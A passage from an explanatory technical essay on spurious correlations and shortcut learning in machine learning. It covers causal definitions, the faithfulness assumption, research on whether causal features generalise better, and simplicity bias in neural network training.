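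- $X$ is a genuine cause of $Y$ if they are dependent in every context and some potential cause $Z$ of $X$ is dependent on $Y$ in some context, but becomes independent of $Y$ when we also hold $X$ fixed. A series of such links also counts.
- $X$ and $Y$ are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context and there are two other variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. In some context $Z_1$ is dependent on $X$ but independent of $Y$, and in some context $Z_2$ is dependent on $Y$ but independent of $X$.

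If $Y$ caused $X$, anything correlated with $Y$ would normally be correlated with $X$ too. $Z$ is correlated with $Y$ but not with $X$, so $Y$ does not cause $X$. $X$ is then called a potential cause of $Y$, because either $X$ causes $Y$ or a hidden common cause influences both. Until someone shows that a potential cause is genuine, it is undecided rather than spurious.

Pearl and Verma's example has four variables: having a cold, having hay fever, sneezing and wiping one's nose. Colds and hay fever are independent of each other, but both are correlated with sneezing. Once we know whether someone is sneezing, neither illness helps to predict nose-wiping. The natural graph has arrows from cold and hay fever to sneezing, and from sneezing to nose-wiping.

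A cold can be identified as a potential cause of sneezing by using hay fever as a third variable. Hay fever is correlated with sneezing but not with colds, so sneezing does not cause colds. There could still be a hidden common cause, such as a draughty office that produces both colds and sneezing.

Sneezing, by contrast, is a genuine cause of nose-wiping, with the cold as the third variable. Suppose that 76% of people with a cold wipe their noses, compared with 37% of people without one, but that among people who are sneezing the figure is 90% either way. If nose-wiping caused sneezing, or if dust caused both, then sneezing would be a common effect on the path from cold to nose-wiping. Colds and nose-wiping would be independent overall and correlated among the people who sneeze, which is the reverse of these figures. (A real cold also makes the nose run without any sneezing. In real data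 a correlation between colds and nose-wiping would probably remain among the people who sneeze, and the test would give no verdict.)

### The marker without the hospital

The third definition can show that the marker's correlation with the illness is spurious even if the file doesn't record which hospital took each X-ray. It requires one variable that affects only the marker and one that affects only the illness. Suppose each hospital has two radiographers who work alternate days, one more careful about markers than the other. At hospital 1, the careful radiographer marks 95% of plates and the other marks 85%. At hospital 0, they mark 15% and 5%. Suppose also that half of the patients at each hospital have had a vaccine that lowers the risk of pneumonia by 20 percentage points.

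| | Marked | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Careful radiographer on duty | 55% | 40% |
| Colleague on duty | 45% | 40% |
| Vaccinated | 50% | 30% |
| Unvaccinated | 50% | 50% |

If markers caused pneumonia, raising the risk from 24% to 56%, the careful radiographer's extra markers would make more of her patients ill, 41.6% compared with 38.4%. The actual rates are equal, so there is no arrow from marker to illness. If pneumonia led radiographers to use markers, unvaccinated patients would have markers more often, about 53% compared with 47%. These rates are also equal in the data, so there is no arrow from illness to marker. Marker and illness are still correlated, so the remaining explanation is a hidden common cause, here the hospital.

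The test is easier when the time order is known. A patient whose X-ray shows pneumonia was ill before the radiographer placed the marker, so the marker cannot have caused the illness. Pearl and Verma's definition for this case needs only one extra variable. When $X$ precedes $Y$, the two are spuriously associated if, in some context where they are dependent, a variable $Z$ is dependent on $X$ but independent of $Y$. With illness as $X$ and the marker as $Y$, vaccination can serve as $Z$, and the analyst does not need to know who was on duty.

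Their other definitions also become simpler. A potential cause is then any earlier variable that is dependent on the later one in every context. For a genuine cause, the third variable and the context must come before $X$, but the third variable no longer has to be a potential cause of $X$. This could settle the question about colds. If having a sick child at home last week is correlated with sneezing, and the correlation disappears when we hold colds fixed, colds are a genuine cause of sneezing.

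According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distribution of just two variables can also show which causes the other, if we assume that the equations are linear and the background factors don't follow a bell curve. But this result also requires the background factors to be independent, which assumes there are no hidden common causes, so the method in this form can't be used to look for one.

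### Stability

In the radiographer test, equal rates of illness count as evidence that an arrow is missing, but two effects that cancel can also produce equal rates. For example, the feeding tube raises the risk of pneumonia by 10 percentage points. Suppose the share of patients given tubes is 20 percentage points higher for a careful nurse than for her colleague, which alone would raise her patients' rate of pneumonia by 2 points. Suppose she also washes her hands more often, which lowers the rate by 2 points. The two nurses' patients are then equally likely to fall ill. Because the nurse on duty is correlated with the tube but not with the illness, and the tube came first, the test wrongly classifies the correlation between tube and pneumonia as spurious.

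Faithfulness, which Pearl calls stability, requires every independence in the data to come from blocked paths in the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Pearl's name fits because an independence that comes from blocked paths remains when the effects change slightly, while one that comes from cancellation disappears.

The same assumption, stability, reconciles these tests with Pearl's claim that no distribution can define a spurious correlation. Verma and Pearl noted that one can always choose a model's parameters to produce independences its graph doesn't imply, and the data then fit a different graph. In the nurses example, one distribution fits both a harmful tube and a harmless one, so an analyst who chooses the harmless one is relying on stability, a causal premise, as well as the data.

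The usual argument for stability is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. For linear models with bell-curve noise and models of discrete variables, the parameter values that violate stability have measure zero, which means that parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never violate it. This argument doesn't cover parameters that people choose deliberately, as they often do. For example, a good thermostat makes the furnace cancel the effect of the weather, so indoor temperature is almost uncorrelated with outdoor temperature even though the weather affects the house.

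Near-cancellation is a bigger practical problem. If the nurse's handwashing lowered the rate by 1.8 points instead of 2, her patients' rate would differ from her colleague's by 0.2 points, and detecting that reliably would take roughly a million patients per nurse. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) reports that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples, despite having measure zero in theory. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) cites a proof that many discovery algorithms are "pointwise but not uniformly consistent" under faithfulness. This means that the error disappears as data accumulate for any one graph and set of parameters, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. To guarantee that one is, researchers assume "strong faithfulness", which requires every correlation the graph allows,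 including those that remain after holding other variables fixed, to exceed a minimum size. This is demanding when there are many variables. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) reports that, in the worst case, the number of variables must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

Researchers differ on whether an analyst can notice a violation. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) says one can only judge whether a violation is plausible, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls violations "often detectable in principle". Both are right about some cases. A violation is detectable if the resulting independences fit no graph, but it can't be detected from the independences alone if they fit the wrong graph perfectly, as they do for the nurses. *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (2023) provides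 tests that catch some but not all violations.

*Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) notes that faithfulness conditions, which Pearl calls stability, are unnecessary when the aim is to estimate an effect by adjustment rather than recover a graph. A hospital that already knows which variables to adjust for should adjust for them rather than try to rediscover the graph from its data.

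### Too little data, hidden causes and badly chosen variables

Independence tests need a lot of data even without near-cancellation. In the marker table, a causal marker would have produced a difference of only 3.2 points between the two radiographers' patients. With 1,000 X-rays for each radiographer, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2.2 points, so a test would often find no significant difference even if the marker were harmful. With about 4,200 X-rays for each, the expected difference would be three times the typical chance difference. Failing to find a correlation is weak evidence of independence unless the sample was large enough to detect one.

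Verma and Pearl note that the sample needed for a reliable test grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations of values, so 2,000 X-rays would average about two per combination. Verma and Pearl suggest checking independence only in the combinations that have enough cases, which makes the test practical but leaves the other combinations unexamined.

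Many discovery methods also assume that there are no hidden common causes. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes this assumption as inevitably violated in real data. Pearl and Verma's definitions allow for hidden common causes, which is why they leave the relation between colds and sneezing undecided.

However, their definitions do not account for selection. Suppose that half the population swims, and that 15% of swimmers have an ear infection compared with 5% of other people. Throat infections affect 10% of both groups, and people go to the clinic if they have either infection. Among the clinic's patients, 43% of swimmers have a throat infection, compared with 69% of non-swimmers. Once we know whether a patient has an ear infection, knowing whether they swim no longer helps to predict a throat infection. If the swimming came before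 the ear infections and the ear infections before the throat infections, this is the pattern of a genuine cause. Someone using the test would therefore conclude that ear infections prevent throat infections, although the correlation exists only because the data are limited to people who visit the clinic. A developer could make the same mistake with a dataset of photographs that were included because somebody liked them.

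The variables have to be well chosen. Two variables that overlap can correlate without any causal link, as Pearson's ratios did because they shared a denominator. A variable can also be too coarse. If the file records only the city and both hospitals are in the same city, holding the city fixed leaves the whole 32-point difference in place. If hospital 1 marked every X-ray and hospital 0 marked none, the marker and the hospital would carry the same information, so the analyst could not compare marked and unmarked X-rays within a hospital, however many there were. Verma and Pearl exclude such deterministic relations from their method.

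### Pixels and words

Raw pixels have most of these faults. The top left pixel shows sky in one photograph and a cow's ear in another, so it doesn't represent the same thing in each image. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. In an ordinary photograph, pixels don't cause one another, because the scene and the camera determine them all. Even a perfect test would only find that pixels correlate through common causes, which is already known. There are also too many pixels to test. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, before the analyst holds anything fixed.

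Words have clearer meanings than pixels, but their effect often depends on their neighbours. If short reviews contain either "good" or "bad", with or without "not" in front, and all four combinations are equally common, then half of the reviews with "good" are positive and half are negative. The choice between "good" and "bad" is therefore uncorrelated with the label. The presence of "not" is also uncorrelated with the label, but the two together determine it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* tries to handle this kind of relation, because ordinary faithfulness would imply that neither word is connected to the label.

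A developer can avoid most of these problems by first turning the images or texts into a few named variables, such as the hospital, whether a marker is present and what kind of ground the animal stands on. People or a separate program then have to record these variables for each case, and their mistakes can distort the test. If the program that identifies the hospital is wrong 10% of the time, the groups it labels "hospital 1" and "hospital 0" each contain patients from both hospitals. With equal numbers of X-rays from each hospital and errors unrelated to marker or illness, about 59.5% of marked patients in the "hospital 1" group would have pneumonia, compared with 40% of unmarked patients. The true figure for hospital 1 is 60% with or without a marker, so the errors would leave a difference of about 20 points where the true difference is zero.

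## Deciding which correlations a model should not use

Even if a hospital establishes that markers and pneumonia correlate only because hospital 1 has sicker patients and uses more markers, it still has to decide whether its model may use the markers. Pearl's causal definition doesn't settle this, and few machine-learning researchers who write about spurious correlations rely on it.

Bell and Wang searched for papers that used the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", added some that those papers cited, and ended up with 287. Only 12 of them described spuriousness in causal terms. Far more objected to a correlation because of what happens when a model uses it:

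| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

One paper can appear in several rows. Sorting the papers took judgement, so other readers might get somewhat different counts. The search terms would also miss papers that call the same problem "confounding". But these limitations are probably too small to hide a widespread causal definition among researchers who use the term "spurious".

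The objections can conflict. Comments that mention a minority group are more often abusive, because such groups attract abuse. Bell and Wang regard this as a stable fact, so a toxicity filter that relies on it could generalise well. But it would also flag harmless comments by people who mention their own group, which is a reason not to use the correlation.

Which parts of a photograph are relevant depends on the labels, as with the cow photographs. Bell and Wang show a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in which an angler holds up a fish called a tench. The correct label is "tench", and the angler is background only because ImageNet has no label for anglers.

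Requiring a model to use only what a human would use can work against the aim of outperforming humans. A model that diagnoses better than doctors may do so because it uses something they overlook.

Generalisation is the most common criterion, but it is incomplete until someone specifies which new data the model has to handle. For any correlation, one can construct a dataset in which it fails. A correlation in photographs might hold in another city but fail on another continent. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which data they mean.

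### Definitions based on association alone

Some formal definitions in machine learning do not mention causes. Ye and colleagues define a spurious correlation as an association between a label and a "spurious attribute" that is "non-predictive" of the label. An attribute associated with the label in the training data does predict the label there, so "non-predictive" must refer to something outside the training data, but they don't specify what. Elsewhere they explain that researchers call such features spurious because the features and their correlations tend to change when real-world data shift, which is the generalisation criterion again.

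Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, which describes a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, use a broader definition. For them, a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ form a spurious correlation whenever

$$P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$$

in the training data. Taken literally, this would make the shape of a cow spurious, since photographs that contain a cow's shape have the label "cow" more often than photographs in general. Ravuru and Srivastava limit the problem by looking only for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. They therefore make a judgement about relevance before they apply the formula.

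A developer can check the formula without knowing any causes. But it uses only the joint distribution of attribute and label, and in the two-hospital example the same distribution fitted both a harmless marker and a harmful one. A developer can therefore use the formula to list correlations to investigate, but not to determine which of them are a problem.

### Spurious but stable, causal but unstable

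Bell and Wang use the moon to show that a spurious correlation can be useful. The moon's phase influences both how bright the night is and how far the tide rises and falls. Neither affects the other, so their correlation is spurious, but a model could still use the brightness of the night to predict the tide. (The relation is not a straight line, because the tidal range is largest at both full moon and new moon.) The correlation will last as long as the moon does, although a model that measured brightness under street lamps would predict the tide incorrectly.

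The correlation between fever and pneumonia is the opposite case, because it is causal but can easily change. If patients start taking a fever-reducing drug before coming to the hospital, a normal temperature is no longer a sign that they are well.

Suppose that 40% of patients have pneumonia, and that 80% of them have a fever, compared with 10% of the other patients. Then 84% of patients with a fever have pneumonia. Giving everyone a fever would leave the rate of pneumonia at 40%, so the experimental spurious effect is 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44. Whenever $x$ doesn't cause $y$, $P(y \mid do(x))$ equals $P(y)$, and the formula that Plecko and Bareinboim use becomes

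$$P(y \mid x) - P(y)$$

This is zero exactly when Ravuru and Srivastava would find no spurious correlation. The two approaches therefore agree on any feature that does not cause the label, and both include effects of the label.

Pearl and Verma's definition does not count correlations such as the one between fever and pneumonia as spurious. A spurious association would require a variable that correlates with pneumonia but not with fever. Anything that makes pneumonia more common also makes fever more common, so no such variable exists unless another effect happens to cancel the increase in fever.

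The vaccine from the earlier hospital example lowers the risk of pneumonia, and patients at both hospitals are equally likely to have received it.

| Correlated with pneumonia | Spurious for Pearl and Verma? | Experimental spurious effect | Spurious for Ravuru and Srivastava? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal marker | Yes | Not zero | Yes |
| Fever | No | Not zero | Yes |
| Vaccination | No | Zero | Yes |

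Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their definition gives the opposite result from the causal one in both examples. The correlation between tide and moonlight is not spurious, but the one between fever and pneumonia is spurious if patients' use of the drug is likely to change.

### How the label was made

Whether a feature is a cause or an effect of the label depends on how the label was produced. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in an imagined conversation between two students. One cites the view of Bernhard Schölkopf, who studies causality in machine learning, that a handwritten digit is an effect of its label because the writer thinks of a number before drawing it. The other replies that most image labels come from people looking at the finished image. In that case the pixels cause the label, and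 the relation should be stable if labellers everywhere read images in the same way.

The students agree that this doesn't cover every dataset. For example, the input could be an X-ray and the label a biopsy result, which doesn't come from looking at the X-ray.

If a radiologist labels chest X-rays for pneumonia by looking at them, a shadow on the lung causes the label. But if the label comes from a laboratory test of the patient's sputum, pneumonia causes both the shadow and the test result, and neither causes the other. The correlation between shadow and label is spurious by the causal definition, even though the shadow is the core feature. A model that had to avoid all correlations that are spurious in this sense could not use the X-ray at all.

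### A worked example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small model that shows what a developer gains and risks by using an effect of the label. It has three variables:

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + u_Y, \qquad x_2 = y + u_2$$

We can think of $x_1$ as exposure to germs, $y$ as the severity of an illness and $x_2$ as body temperature, each measured as a difference from its average. The background factors $u_1$, $u_Y$ and $u_2$ are independent. In one version, $u_1$ and $u_Y$ have variance 10 and $u_2$ has variance 1. The task is to predict $y$ with the smallest average squared error.

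The best prediction from the cause alone is $x_1$ itself. It misses $u_Y$, so its error is 10. The effect $x_2$ is a much more precise guide, because it differs from $y$ only by $u_2$. The best combination weights each feature by its precision:

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{11}x_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}x_2$$

The combination's error is $(10 + 100)/121$, or about 0.91. Anyone who compared the two predictors on held-out data from the same source would choose the combination.

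Now suppose $x_2$ becomes unrelated to $y$ but keeps its variance of 21, as if someone had shuffled the temperature readings among the patients. The combination still puts most of its weight on $x_2$, so its error rises to about 35.6, while always predicting the average severity would give an error of 20. The table also shows the errors for two other changes, calculated from the same equations.

| Conditions | Error using $x_1$ | Error using both | Error of always predicting the mean |
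|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10 | 0.91 | 20 |
| $x_2$ unrelated to $y$ | 10 | 35.6 | 20 |
| Variance of $u_1$ and $u_Y$ falls to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Effect of $x_1$ on $y$ reversed | 50 | 1.24 | 20 |

In the third row, temperature still responds to illness as before. But the severity of the illness now varies so little that the noise in $x_2$ is much larger than that variation, and the combination is again worse than predicting the mean. The best weights depend on how much $y$ varies, and would be 1/21 and 20/21 if the variance of $u_1$ and $u_Y$ were 20. The best coefficient for $x_1$ alone is 1 in either case, so Arjovsky and colleagues call that correlation invariant and the others spurious.

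They also prove the stronger result that the predictor using only $x_1$ is the only one whose error stays finite under every change they allow. If a predictor gives any weight to $x_2$, a large enough value of $x_2$ can make its error arbitrarily large. This is the theoretical case for using only the direct causes of a label.

The result assumes that the average of $y$ given its direct causes stays the same, which rules out the last row of the table. If exposure began to protect people instead of harming them, the predictor based on the cause would be far worse than guessing, while the combination would still do well because temperature would still track the illness. So the causal predictor is safe against changes in everything except the mechanism that produces the label.

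Guarding against the worst case also increases the average error if the worst case is unlikely. Suppose that temperature is uninformative for some patients and as informative as before for the rest. The combination has a lower average error than the causal predictor as long as temperature is uninformative for fewer than about 26% of patients. At 10%, its error is about 4.4, less than half that of the causal predictor.

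### Testing whether causal features generalise better

The theory suggests that models should do better in new domains, meaning separate populations or sources of data, if they use only causes of the label. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with named features such as age or education. Each task had several domains, so the researchers could train a model in some and test it in others.

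They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose effect on the label was plausible but uncertain, and features that the label might also affect. In some tasks they also identified features that the label affected.

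In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups. The causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people may change their diet after a diagnosis or gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease were among the effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, using many types of model on each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the models with every available feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than the causal models did. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

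The comparison with the strictly causal features is less informative than it looks. Those sets were often tiny, with only five of the 7,491 features in two tasks about intensive care. In seven of the 16 tasks, most models trained on the causal features gave the more common answer every time. Such a model's accuracy is just the share of cases with that answer. If the share falls from 80% to 70% in a new domain, accuracy falls by 10 points, whether or not the label's causes work the same way there.

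The arguably causal sets are a better test because they contained far more of the useful information. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using these sets lost about as much accuracy between domains as models using all features. Restricting a model to likely causes therefore gave no measurable protection against this loss, even when the model had enough features to predict well.

Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered effects of the label. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks. This fits the worked example, where an effect of the label improves the prediction as long as its relation to the label mostly holds in the new domain.

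Mistakes in sorting the features probably don't explain the results. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none clearly beat the full set. The exceptions came from a task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill plainly affects whether the student gets the answer right, so dropping a cause improved generalisation, which Nastl and Hardt could not explain.

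Software did not find better causal features either. One standard causal discovery algorithm identified causes in only four of the 14 tasks tested. For unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though this is more likely a result of being unemployed. Training methods designed to find invariant relations, including the one Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, also failed to beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

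### Objections to the test

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. They examined the three tasks in which Nastl and Hardt had found the largest gaps between causal features and all features. In the income task, the relation between income and both race and place of birth varied a lot between domains. In a task about public health insurance, the same was true of age and of difficulties with memory and eyesight. Many non-causal features hardly shifted, so it is unsurprising that adding them helped.

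Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or had data with unmeasured common causes. A simpler possibility is that the data omitted some of the label's direct causes. Under the theory, the label's relationship to all its direct causes together is stable, but its correlation with any one of them need not be. Suppose that age and smoking both cause an illness, and that older people smoke more in one city while younger people smoke more in another. In data that omit smoking, age will predict the illness differently in the two cities, even though both causes have the same effects everywhere. Machlanski and colleagues also note that data rarely include every cause, so the theory's conditions seldom hold in practice.

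Their criticism that Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether features were stable before choosing them is weaker. A researcher who keeps only the stable causal features can't test whether causal features are stable.

They also ran a simulation in which the label was the sum of a causal feature, a group of non-causal features and noise. A model with all the features did better than a model with only the causal feature when the test data matched the training data, but worse when the sign of the non-causal part was reversed in the test data. This shows that dropping features helps when their relation to the label reverses. It doesn't show that such features are usually non-causal, because the simulation reversed only the non-causal part. Reversing the causal part instead would have favoured the other features.

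Both groups accept the mathematics but disagree about what follows from the experiment. Nastl and Hardt think that the theory's assumptions are unrealistic for ordinary tables of data, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods perform better. They point out that even true causal effects vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Machlanski and colleagues answer that causal reasoning still helps work out which shifts to expect and which non-causal features will stay stable, even if it doesn't provide a simple rule for selecting features.

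The experiment supports using all the features when the new domains resemble the old ones. Nastl and Hardt's reason is that if domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best prediction for each combination is the same in all of them, so a model that has learned it doesn't need to change. Using all the features is much riskier where a correlation could reverse, as it did when the two hospitals swapped their ways of using markers. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals, where the background changes with the camera's location.

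### Can a single word be a legitimate clue?

In text, every word is a possible feature, and nearly every word correlates at least slightly with the label. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in tasks requiring real understanding of language, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious, because what a word contributes depends on the words around it. Jacob Eisenstein examined this claim in *Informativeness and invariance* (2022) and showed that changing a word can leave the label the same even when the two are correlated, and can change the label even when they are not.

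Suppose a film director's name appears mostly in positive reviews because she makes good films. Replacing her name with another would not make any review more or less positive, so the correlation between the name and the label is spurious. In the earlier example, short reviews contained "good" or "bad", and half of the reviews with each word had "not" in front of it. The choice between the two words was uncorrelated with the label, but swapping them would have reversed the meaning of every review.

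Suppose, more realistically, that "not" appears in front only 20% of the time, whichever word follows. Then 80% of the reviews with "good" are positive, and this correlation is causal and relevant to the task because it comes entirely from what the word does to the meaning. A model that used only this correlation would still be wrong about every "not good". Gardner and colleagues are right that no single word should decide the answer, but a model should learn how "good" combines with "not" rather than ignore "good".

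Real datasets reflect both the meaning of the text and the habits of the people who wrote it. In MNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are.

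Part of the correlation between "never" and contradiction is legitimate, because adding "never" to a sentence often does make it contradict another. But MNLI's workers were also asked to write sentences that contradicted a given one, and adding "never" is an easy way to do that. The requested label therefore influenced their choice of words. Like the correlation between pneumonia and fever, this one is causal and depends on circumstances. It could weaken or disappear in sentences that people wrote for some other purpose.

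Collecting more data in the same way would not help. Ravuru and Srivastava credit Gardner and colleagues with showing that systematic bias among the people who create a dataset makes spurious correlations more pronounced as the dataset grows. One reason is that chance variation shrinks as the sample grows, while the bias does not. If a word shifts the share of one of two equally common labels by 2 percentage points, the shift is hard to distinguish from chance in 100 examples but not in 10,000.

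### Questions to ask about a correlation

**What does the label record, and who produced it?** If radiologists labelled the X-rays, the model learns to imitate their readings, but if the labels came from a laboratory test, it learns to predict the test result.

**What produces the correlation, and what could change it?** The marker predicts pneumonia because of a habit at two hospitals, which a new manager could change in a day. The correlation between moonlight and tides is more stable because both depend on the moon's orbit.

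**Will the correlation change before the developer can retrain the model?** Moneda describes a collection of news articles about Brazilian football clubs, which he updates every month. A player's name helps identify which club an article is about, but only until the player transfers. The correlation is temporary but not accidental, and a developer who retrains the model after each transfer window could reasonably use it.

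**Would using the correlation be wrong even if it never failed?** In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so a model trained to recognise hair colour tends to use gender as well. Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm. But a hiring model that used gender would be objectionable however accurate it was, and testing its accuracy in new domains would not reveal the problem.

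**How much accuracy does the feature add, and how much would the model lose if the correlation failed?** At the two hospitals, always answering "no pneumonia" is right for 60% of X-rays. Going by the marker is right for 66%, but only for 34% if the hospitals swap habits. Choosing the marker over the constant answer would therefore gain 6 points or lose 26, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a swap is below about 19%. If the model can also use the lungs in the image, the marker would probably add less than 6 points, and the developer should accept even less risk.

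## Predicting when training will favour a shortcut

A developer who decides that a model should not use the marker still has to estimate whether ordinary training will lead the model to use it. The easiest case to work out is an ideal learner, which has the exact probabilities in the training data and makes the most accurate prediction they allow. A real network can rely on a shortcut for the same reason as the ideal learner, but also because of how training works.

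### The ideal learner

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that the animal's shape points to the right label in 80% of photographs (many are blurred), and that the ground does so in 95%. Suppose also that shape and ground are independent given the label, so blur is no more common on sand than on grass. The log-odds of a feature, the logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, measure how strong its evidence is:

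$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39, \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

Log-odds from independent features add. When shape and ground agree, the total is 4.33, or a 99% chance of being right. When they disagree, the log-odds favour the ground's answer by 1.56, or an 83% chance that it is right. The ideal learner therefore always follows the ground, and the shape only changes its confidence.

More core features can change this. Suppose the animal's head, back and legs each indicate the right label 80% of the time, independently given the label. Two that agree have combined log-odds of 2.77, slightly less than the ground's 2.94, but three have 4.16. An ideal learner with all three features therefore predicts against the ground only when all three contradict it.

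| Rule | Average | Majority groups | Minority groups | If the ground becomes uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core feature alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ideal learner with the ground and one core feature | 95% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Majority vote of three core features | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Ideal learner with the ground and three core features | 96.8% | 99.2% | 51.2% | 75.2% |

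A small change in the data can greatly change accuracy in the minority groups. With two core features and ground that matches 95% of the time, the ideal learner gets every minority case wrong. If the ground matched 94% of the time, the ground's log-odds would fall to 2.75, two agreeing core features would outweigh it, and accuracy in the minority groups would rise to 64%.

Better optimisation would not help, because the ideal learner is already as accurate as possible on data like the training data. If a core feature were always right, its log-odds would be infinite and the ideal learner would ignore the ground, but real networks often use a shortcut even then.

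### Preference for simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets whose features all predict the label but differ in how complicated a rule they need. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible. One piece is enough if one label has the feature's high values and the other has the low values, but the boundary needs four if the labels alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

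One dataset had 50 features, one that needed a single cut to separate the classes and 49 that needed four. Any one of them was enough for perfect accuracy. After training, the researchers shuffled features' values among the test cases to break the features' link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex ones changed neither their answers nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of cases and reached 100% accuracy.

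Image classifiers behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The most surprising result came from data in which a simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while complex features always did. Using a complex feature would have given 100% accuracy, but the networks relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data from the same source, even after an extensive search for better training settings.

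The early steps of training suggest why. Take a feature with three bands, where one label has the value 0 and the other has −1 or +1 equally often, so the feature's average is 0 for both labels. At the start, a network's weights are small and random, and each unit responds to roughly half of the inputs. The first updates therefore mostly strengthen simple features whose averages differ between the labels, while the updates to the banded feature from examples at −1 and +1 nearly cancel. Once a simple feature has reduced the loss, later updates are small. For a network with one hidden layer and a dataset of this kind, Shah and colleagues proved that the simple feature's weight ends up larger than the banded features' weights by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

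*Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, describes further evidence for this order of learning, in which networks first learn differences in the average input for each label, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. It also raises an alternative explanation, that networks favour frequent patterns, and simple patterns happen to be frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. If so, a rare shortcut would be less of a threat than its simplicity suggests.

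Most of these experiments used artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general definition, so researchers build datasets where the features are obvious. The preference is not absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photographs in the digit task, found with a method that treats the top-ranked parts of a network's spectrum as its most important features.

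The amount of data may matter as well. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimise the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. A more complex rule is favoured only if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule. For example, a shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per label. If a perfect core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total after about 35,000 cases. With a shortcut that is right 99.9% of the time, this would take about 877,000 cases, and with a perfect shortcut it would never happen. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order this theory predicts, on a partly artificial benchmark. The 10,000-bit figure is invented, and nobody has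 an easy way to measure the real difference for rules that classify photographs.

### Skewed geometry and skewed counts

Training can favour a shortcut even when the core feature is simple and perfectly accurate. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, deliberately studied tasks where this should not happen. In these tasks, the core feature always determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing, and a linear boundary on that feature alone separates the labels. The shortcut takes only two values, is independent of the core feature given the label, and enters the input separately from it.

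They still found the problem when they trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added "background colour" that matched the label more often than not. The more often colour and label had matched in training, the less accurate the classifiers were when tested with the colours reversed. They traced such failures to two kinds of skew in the data.

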